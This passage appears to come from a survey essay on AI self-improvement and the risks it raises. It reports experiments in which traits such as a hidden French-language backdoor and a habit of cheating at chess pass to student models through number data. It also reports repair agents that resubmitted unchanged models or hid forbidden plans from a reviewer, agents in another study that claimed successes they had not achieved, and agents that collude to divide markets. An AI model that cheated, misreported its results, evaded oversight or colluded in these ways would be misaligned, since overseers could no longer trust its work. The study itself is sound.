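The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. It rules out only a method that correctly classifies every program as safe or harmful. A cautious checker could answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know", and people could refuse to run anything it didn't call safe. They would reject some harmless programs but could still keep out every harmful one. The theorem also applies to software in general, yet engineers still prove useful things about particular programs. It concerns predictions made before a program runs, so it doesn't show that people can't stop one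 that is already running.

One of the paper's examples has since shown that particular cases can be solved even when the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is the simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases.

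Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't be so restricted. The theorem doesn't establish this claim about what useful systems need. People could leave the program itself unrestricted and limit what it can do, for example by letting it propose drugs that only human laboratories can make and test. Such limits might fail against a very capable system, but the cause would be its abilities or people's mistakes, not the theorem. The more pressing difficulty today is that nobody can read a large neural network's aims from its billions of numbers. Research might reduce that difficulty, though it couldn't change Turing's result.

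### The case for a slower and more manageable course

The economist Robin Hanson has long disputed the idea that a single system would race ahead of the world. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress usually comes from many modest improvements spread across organisations that trade with and copy one another. A project that improved itself in isolation would have to outpace the combined progress of everyone else. If gains are diffuse, all later systems are unlikely to descend from a single flawed one, and rivals could help to keep any one system in check. But Critch's story depends on diffuse gains, and in Burtsev's model a group of developers can amplify one another's progress even if none could do so alone. Hanson's argument therefore makes a sudden takeover by one system less likely, but it does not rule out a process that nobody controls.

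The best-known recent alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, as they have with other tools. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

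Their main reason is that a technology changes society only after several slow steps. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, list four: new methods, products based on them, early use, and the adaptation of people and organisations. A language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is a product. Good test results for the model don't show that the product is useful. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the effects of greater capability will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially, even if its capabilities accelerated.

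80,000 Hours disagrees about the pace of adoption. It argues that AI systems able to do a whole job could step into existing roles, so they would spread much faster than technologies that required companies to reorganise. This depends on AI becoming a reliable substitute for workers, which is also disputed.

Narayanan's most recent statement, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), narrows the disagreement. He said that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any milestone in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work. He also observed that software engineers and AI researchers are having to adapt before other professions. The slow steps of adoption that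 protect the rest of the economy take much less time in an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works. The normal-technology view therefore answers fears that society will soon be unable to manage without AI better than it answers fears about what happens inside AI companies.

Slow adoption would give people more time to write rules, preserve skills and notice mistakes. But the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly, because the gradual loss of influence they describe could also take decades. They and Narayanan differ mainly over what people would do with the time. Narayanan thinks people have a great deal of collective power to shape how AI changes work, the economy and democracy, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI would weaken that power while people were still deciding how to use it.

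## AI systems set to improve AI systems: the experiments

How much time people have to respond depends partly on how well AI systems can improve AI, which researchers can test directly. They give an agent something to improve, such as its own scaffold or a program that trains a model, and measure the improvement. In a few cases they have given the agent a whole research question instead.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

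Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. Their system begins with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or replace whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring.
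2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and promising agents go on to attempt more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported faults in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used during its search, so part of the gain on those tasks didn't carry over to the rest.

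The agents gave themselves a tool that showed files line by line and replaced only the chosen text. They also began attempting a task several times and having a model pick the best attempt. These changes helped other models too. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the first agent, rather than its improved successors, wrote every change. The agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the study's best evidence of recursion, because it suggests that agents in the full system had become better at improving agents as well as at fixing software. A version that kept only the latest agent also did worse, since one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive allowed the search to recover from such changes. Twice on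 the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a new agent scored below its parent but still led to better ones.

The underlying model never changed, which limits how much such a system can improve. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a task, a scaffold that allows five independent attempts raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 67%, though the model still has to identify the correct one. If the task is beyond the model, more attempts don't help. The same model also proposes the changes to the scaffold, so it may run out of useful changes to propose. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because it takes so much computing power. Meanwhile, new models have raised scores much further. According to Anthropic, models went from the low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly 100% in two years.

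Later systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of several successors discussed in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), estimates an agent's potential from how well all its descendants perform. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that produces the changes. In the original system, people had written this procedure, which told agents where to look for improvements, and had designed it for programming. Getting better at programming also makes an agent better at rewriting its own code, but getting better at reviewing papers may not. The team therefore tried two tasks outside programming: predicting whether conferences had accepted certain research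 papers, and writing the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives test scores, which for the self-improving systems are medians of five runs.

| Task | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, adapted by hand | Hyperagents | Human-designed solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acceptance | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Designing robot rewards | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

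The first agent scored zero on paper review only because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the gain came from learning the format. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version isn't statistically significant, though Hyperagents reached its score without anyone adapting it. Its Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's, so making the improvement procedure editable brought no clear advantage in programming.

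A further test separated skill at a task from skill at improving agents. The team took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their improvement procedures, and gave them 50 rounds to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original procedure achieved nothing in the median run. The evolved procedures produced substantial gains, and a follow-up test found that nearly all of the benefit came from the procedures rather than from task skills that came with them. The agents had learned, for example, to keep a lasting memory and to track their performance. The ability to improve can therefore itself improve, at least on a small scale, a possibility Yudkowsky made central to his idea of self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this improvement accelerates itself. The models, tasks and evaluation method all stayed fixed, as did the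 rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### Faster algorithms and training code

Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar evolutionary search to improve algorithms. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the experiments that reported gains on mathematical and computing tasks. A human expert has to define the measure of success in advance, as Trehan and Chopra note in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). Such results are also hard to compare with human effort, because developers tend to report their successes.

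Anthropic has run the same test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic doesn't say what a researcher could achieve in a month, so the test doesn't show how far Claude exceeds the human limit. A 52-fold gain also requires starting code with a lot of room for improvement.

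Code that people have already optimised for years leaves much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a small language model to a set prediction error on eight chips as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent contributions, according to METR (2026).

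In July, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the human above it. METR estimated, mainly from interviews with two leading contributors, that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

METR then had six models try to beat the record from March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000. At the human rate, that sum would buy an improvement of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, with expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the timings.

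The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made and would have accepted about 70% of them, though these accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speed-up. Some of the changes were good. For example, GPT-5.5 found from its logs that loading the data was slow and rewrote that part of the program. But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", which is unlikely to help with other models. He rejected some changes as too brittle, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

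The dollar figures are very uncertain. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a person could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if that improvement cost $10,000. METR thinks its agents wasted money on trial runs, which made up most of their spending, but doubts a cheaper set-up would have produced a much larger speed-up. The study tested agents working alone, so people who used agents as assistants might have done better than people or agents working alone.

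METR explains the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the fruit within reach, and spending more on the agents after that achieves little. This would account for both the 52-fold gain on Anthropic's test and the 1.5% gain on NanoGPT.

The study also offers evidence on whether ideas get harder to find. People needed about the same amount of labour for each 1% improvement as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, this would put β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, close to 0. A value that low would make an explosion more likely if AI could do all the research, but the agents couldn't keep up with people for long. METR's estimates of human labour are rough, and METR doubts that research would stay equally easy over a wider range.

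### Choosing what to try

Anthropic also gave agents more freedom in a project it published in April 2026. Agents running on Claude looked for ways a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings. On the project's scale, 0% was the weak model's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

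The agents spent perhaps ten times as many hours on the problem as the two researchers, so the contest was unequal. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Even so, the agents did more than adjust settings in code someone else had written.

Another Anthropic test compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's researchers. Anthropic searched work sessions for moments when a researcher took a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the 129 comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

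Anthropic acknowledges that this test doesn't compare human and AI judgement on equal terms, because it picked moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. A model could often win by suggesting any sensible alternative. A Claude judge may also prefer Claude's way of reasoning. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score alone, though with 129 comparisons each score has a margin of error of about eight points.

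### Whole research projects

Trehan and Chopra tried to automate the whole process of turning an idea into a paper, using models from 2025. Six agents handled the stages from generating ideas to outlining the paper, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and ran the experiments. After asking researchers who had written related papers for advice, they selected four ideas, three of which failed. In one case, a training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one instead of fixing the problem. The agents also used outdated software despite instructions, lost track of earlier decisions and reported success after obvious failures.

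The fourth attempt led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra still had to tone down exaggerated claims in the draft.

Kirgis and colleagues doubt that conference acceptance is strong evidence of an AI system's research ability, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviews are also inconsistent. Experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process had been rerun.

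They therefore took questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, gave them to agents, and asked researchers who had written those submissions to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for chips and full access to the web.

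The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the scaffold, which people had to do. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' research judgement was much weaker. Both began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few detectors without success, then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

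AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors found. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but neither started again, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

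Two papers are a very small sample. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was that an agent had a 30% chance of producing an acceptable paper. If that was right, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time. Kirgis and colleagues made five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited.

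Engineering failures stopped much of the work in Trehan and Chopra's study but not in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which used newer models. The two studies differ too much for a comparison to measure the progress. Agents in both showed poor judgement, with the earlier ones claiming successes they hadn't achieved and the later ones giving up on promising ideas too soon.

### From single tasks to a closed loop

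The large gains all came on tasks where a program could score each attempt. Anthropic's supervision project suggests that a reliable score may matter more than whether agents have to think of their own experiments. With a score, the agents could try many ideas and keep what worked. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had only written reviews to guide them, and they couldn't tell which criticisms mattered most. The NanoGPT results show that a score isn't enough once the easy improvements have been made.

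How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much AI research a program can score. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up much of the work without better judgement, at least for the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from broad ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. But people still have to choose what to score, and the brittle changes to NanoGPT show that agents can meet a target without achieving what the target's designers wanted.

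None of these experiments had an AI model build its own successor. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents ran for 80 to 100 rounds, but only the scaffolds changed. Anthropic's training-code test covers several generations of Claude but does not show how much each one helped build the next. In July 2026, Schlak reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself.

To test the whole loop, researchers would have to let a model train its successor, let the successor do the same, and see whether the gains grew or shrank while human help and computing power stayed constant. This is difficult because a model that can do research takes months to train, and a NanoGPT model, which takes less than two minutes, can't do research.

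## What passes between models and between agents: the experiments

Developers already use language models to write training data, filter it and grade other models' answers, and one model can influence another through each of these jobs. A model that helps to build its successor may therefore pass on unwanted traits as well as skill. The argument from inherited flaws depends on such traits getting past the people who check the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an experiment in which a trait got past a strict filter, an effect they called subliminal learning.

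### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers instruct the first copy, the teacher, to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they train the second copy, the student, on the remaining replies, without showing it the owl instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a teacher that loved cats. With the training settings that worked best, a student trained on about 26,000 number sequences named the cat 87% of the time.

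Researchers still disagree about how the preference passes from teacher to student. One plausible explanation depends on the two having started as the same network. The instruction to love cats slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers. To imitate those numbers, the student has to change its own weights (its adjustable values), and one of the simplest changes that works also makes it favour cats. Feng and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They got the 87% figure using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), set to allow only very simple changes to the weights. When training could alter all the weights freely, the figure was 3%, perhaps because the student could memorise the sequences instead. With 500,000 sequences, which are harder to memorise, the unrestricted student acquired the preference too.

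Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of one base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026). This limits what one generation of models can pass to the next, because a model pretrained from scratch has a different base. But companies also make many versions of a model from the same base, and a preference could pass between those versions.

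The condition has exceptions, too. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions and a judge told which preference to look for removes suspicious answers, but some preferences still get through. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that they can reach a different model if the questions cover many subjects. Later studies traced this to faint clues in the wording, so a better filter might stop it.

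Some researchers doubt that the effect extends much beyond harmless preferences such as a love of owls. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that instructing a teacher in this way produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for a more complex bias, the statement that AI is superior to humans. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, called the channel fragile. One of their students named the wolf 50% of the time when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it did so 13% of the time, close to the untrained model's 9%. Feng and colleagues have since shown that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, but the finding that it is sensitive to context still stands.

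Dubiński and colleagues transferred more worrying traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, a hidden trigger that security researchers call a backdoor. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training. As a control, they also trained students on numbers from unaltered or randomly altered teachers. Those students cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

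Skills can pass in the same way. A model that counted letters correctly 27% of the time improved to 44% after training on 11,000 answers to unrelated questions, all written by a model that was good at counting. When the answers to the same questions came from the original model, accuracy stayed at 27%.

Every student showed the trait less strongly than its teacher. The chess teacher tried to cheat in every game, and its students acquired about half of its extra tendency to cheat. If each later generation also acquired half, only about 6% of that extra tendency would remain after four generations. A trait passed on only in this way would fade, but one that also helped models score well in their own training, as cheating can, might grow. These experiments covered only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show which would happen.

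These experiments weaken one safeguard, because they suggest that a company can't rely on reading its training data to find out what a model will learn from it. Feng and colleagues point out that the same data can transmit a trait strongly under one training method and hardly at all under another. Testing the student model after training is more informative, but only if someone thinks to test for the trait.

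### Agents that become less safe as they learn

An agent can also learn unsafe behavior from its own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that updated one of four parts: the model's weights, a memory of past tasks, a set of tools, or the workflow (the steps that combine several model calls into an answer). The agents became less safe, though nobody designed the updates to have that effect.

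In the memory experiment, a coding agent repaired software for three rounds and noted which strategies worked. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes. In the workflow experiment, an automatic process searched for 20 rounds for the steps that produced the best code. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose the best. For harmful requests, this could mean selecting the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. In one case, the workflow selected a program that actually communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. The table gives the results, and its last column shows the effect of adding a short warning to the agent's instructions.

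| Part updated | Harmful requests | Before | After | After a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. In a model that had retrained itself on its own data, further safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

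Safety declined gradually in models that retrained themselves, but suddenly in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and concluded that refunds please customers. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at a time, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but the cause is clear from their logs.

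Agents ran into trouble when they used tools they had written themselves in a new setting. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and later use it on an archive that someone had built to reach files outside the intended folder. Agents behaved unsafely in about 65% of such cases. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, while others were sound but the agent failed to check what it fed into them.

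It is less clear how much of the damage in the memory experiment came from the lessons themselves. The agent with notes also had more text to read, and extra text alone can change how a model behaves. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that refusal rates shift by 30 to 70% when a model works with very long texts. It also describes a simpler way for memory to fail. An agent that runs out of space summarises its history, and the summary may leave out an instruction, such as one to ask before acting.

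### Agents that repair other models

Short warnings are a weak form of repair, but AI systems can also retrain a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to remove ten failures from small open models. The failures included deception, flattery, and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the target model on one chip, received a score, and posted the result to a forum where the other agents could build on it.

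The score combined three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the shares, which penalises uneven progress. Two shares of 0.5 give a mean of 0.5, but shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.3. A method that left any test unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also kept one test hidden and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

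For all ten failures, the top-scoring method improved the model's result on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers had also proposed methods, and the agents beat the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see its score and revise it, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150.

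A weaker model could also help repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The repaired model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, so only part of the 65% is due to the repair.

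The argument from inherited flaws depends on repair, and this study suggests that repair could be fast and cheap for faults that people can already measure, at about $4 an hour to run each agent. But the agents need a score to improve, so the method can't help with failures that nobody has anticipated. It could also miss a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. And Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in a self-improvement loop would go through.

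The researchers doing the repair might also make mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company could then wrongly believe that its next system was safe, even if no agent intended this. Agents in the repair study did cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded these attempts, but acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

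They also expect repair to fall behind as models take on longer tasks. A failure that appears only after days of work takes days to observe, so agents can try far fewer fixes, while feedback on capability stays easier to get.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

The agents in the repair study worked together through a forum that researchers had designed for them. Agents from different companies may meet with no such preparation. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the possible failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

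- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but act in ways that don't fit together.
- Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and end up with an outcome that they could have improved for some without making others worse off. It includes overfishing as well as war.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that chose actions for simulated cars. They trained one model on the American rule of moving right to let an ambulance pass, and the other on the Indian rule of moving left. Cars failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it, although each model had learned a sensible rule and both had the same goal of letting the ambulance through. Communication would solve the problem in principle, but cars may not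 have time for it.

The report also presents a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on cooperation over successive generations of agents. Groups of GPT-4 agents cooperated about 70% of the time at first and less in later generations. Groups of Gemini agents often stayed below 60% and varied the most. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so a capability test would not have predicted these differences in cooperation.

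Seven conditions make such failures more likely, according to Hammond and colleagues, largely regardless of the agents' goals:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't, which allows deception and can cause bargaining to fail.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents or in their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour unwanted habits, such as aggressive bargaining.
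- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour.
- Problems of commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or they make threats they can't take back.
- Emergent agency: a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Weaknesses in multi-agent security: attackers can use many agents at once, or spread an attack from one agent to the next.

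The two that bear most on human control are destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, because testing each agent separately can miss both.

### Feedback, cycles and chaos

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent responds to any change in the other's behaviour with a change 0.9 times as large, and the other responds with a change 1.2 times as large. Each exchange then multiplies a disturbance by 1.08, so after 20 exchanges it is 4.7 times its original size. If the second agent's response were 1.1 times as large instead of 1.2, each exchange would multiply the disturbance by 0.99, and it would slowly die away. Testing either agent with a partner that didn't respond would reveal no growth.

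Hammond and colleagues call the first case a feedback loop. They use the term "phase transition" for an abrupt change in a group's behaviour after a small change in conditions, like the switch from fading to growth. The danger of feedback loops often comes from their speed, because automated traders may go through many exchanges before anyone can step in.

Agents that learn add a further difficulty because their strategies change as well as their actions. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always switch to whatever would have beaten the other's last move will keep cycling through the same moves. The same can happen with Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. A single program using it will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several programs learning together may never settle. Cycles aren't always harmful, but they can defeat a system's purpose. For example,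 some auctions have rules that make honest bidding the best strategy, but automated bidders that keep adjusting to one another may fail to arrive at honest bids.

Learning agents can also behave chaotically, with tiny differences at the start leading to completely different results. Mathematical work suggests that chaos may become normal as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in frontier AI systems, and most of the theory concerns simple learning rules in small, abstract games. Unlike the learners in those games, language models don't usually update after every exchange, although agents with a growing memory come closer to doing so.

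Even without chaos, an agent may face partners unlike any in its training. A negotiating agent trained only with partners that bargain in similar ways may be far too confident when it meets a different kind. Its competitors also keep adapting, so a test it passed before release can soon be out of date.

### Goals and biases that belong to the group

Emergent agency can involve new abilities or new goals. The patchwork of specialised agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe would be an example of new abilities. So would a set of models that each refuse dangerous work but together complete it, because each one receives only a harmless part.

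Market experiments suggest what a group goal might look like. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which language-model agents chose how much to sell and learned to divide markets between them, though nobody had told them to collude. A small example shows why dividing markets is profitable. Suppose two firms can sell in two markets, production costs nothing, and the price in each market is 100 minus the total quantity on sale. If both firms compete in both markets, each sells about 33 units in each, the price is about 33, and each firm earns about 2,200. If each firm takes one market for itself, it sells 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 2,500. Customers then pay about 50% more per unit, the same price they would pay if a single company controlled both markets.

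Whether the pair has a goal is debatable, since each agent's pursuit of its own profit explains the outcome. Speaking of a group goal would be more natural if the agents restored the high price after someone disturbed the arrangement, for instance by replacing one of them. Pierucci and colleagues report that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, but that rules an outside system enforces as the agents act can reduce collusion.

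Ashery and colleagues (2025) found that populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction, and that a committed minority could then overturn them. According to Pierucci and colleagues, such groups can become biased even when their members show no bias on their own. To see how this could happen, suppose that 51% of a large population prefers one of two options, and that in each round every agent looks at three others at random and adopts the majority's choice. After ten rounds, about 92% would prefer the option that began with 51%. A tester would need roughly 10,000 trials to detect a 51% preference in a single agent.

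This kind of bias could be harmless, such as a preference for one name over another. But if agents decided which suppliers to trust or which research ideas to pursue, the group could drift towards a choice that testing each agent alone would not have predicted. A committed minority increases the risk because someone could plant one deliberately, though people could also use one to correct a bad convention.

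### From small experiments to large systems

Most of this evidence comes from small groups and artificial tasks. Researchers have simulated much larger populations of language models, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that watching them can't reveal what causes a pattern, because the design of the platform, the similarity of the agents and the timing of their actions all contribute. They recommend changing one feature at a time. In one of their experiments, agents read a shared news feed, and the researchers controlled how many likes each story showed and where it appeared, to tell which made agents follow one another.

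The safety measurements are also unreliable as general guides. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks for agent safety and found that most use restricted test environments, and that they test outside pressures, such as harmful requests, more often than problems that arise inside an agent. When they ran twelve models on four benchmarks, the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). So although the halving of refusals in the memory experiment is strong evidence about requests for harmful code, it only weakly indicates how the agent would behave in other situations.

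Few experiments combine self-improvement with interaction. The workflow study comes close, because an automatic search changed how several model calls worked together. In the repair study, when Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on flattery, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Sharing results may have sped up the work, but each figure comes from a single run. In both studies the underlying model stayed the same. If agents retrained the model they all ran on, a trait hidden in the new training data could reach all of them at once, including those assigned to check the others.

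## How much AI research is done by AI: the developers' records

In the experiments, researchers gave agents a task and measured the result. The companies that build frontier models can also see how much of their everyday research is done by agents, and three of them published figures in 2026.

| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
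| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Google | Share of new code that AI wrote | 50% in early 2026 | At least 75% by October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work | Not published | 3.1 in mid-August 2026 |

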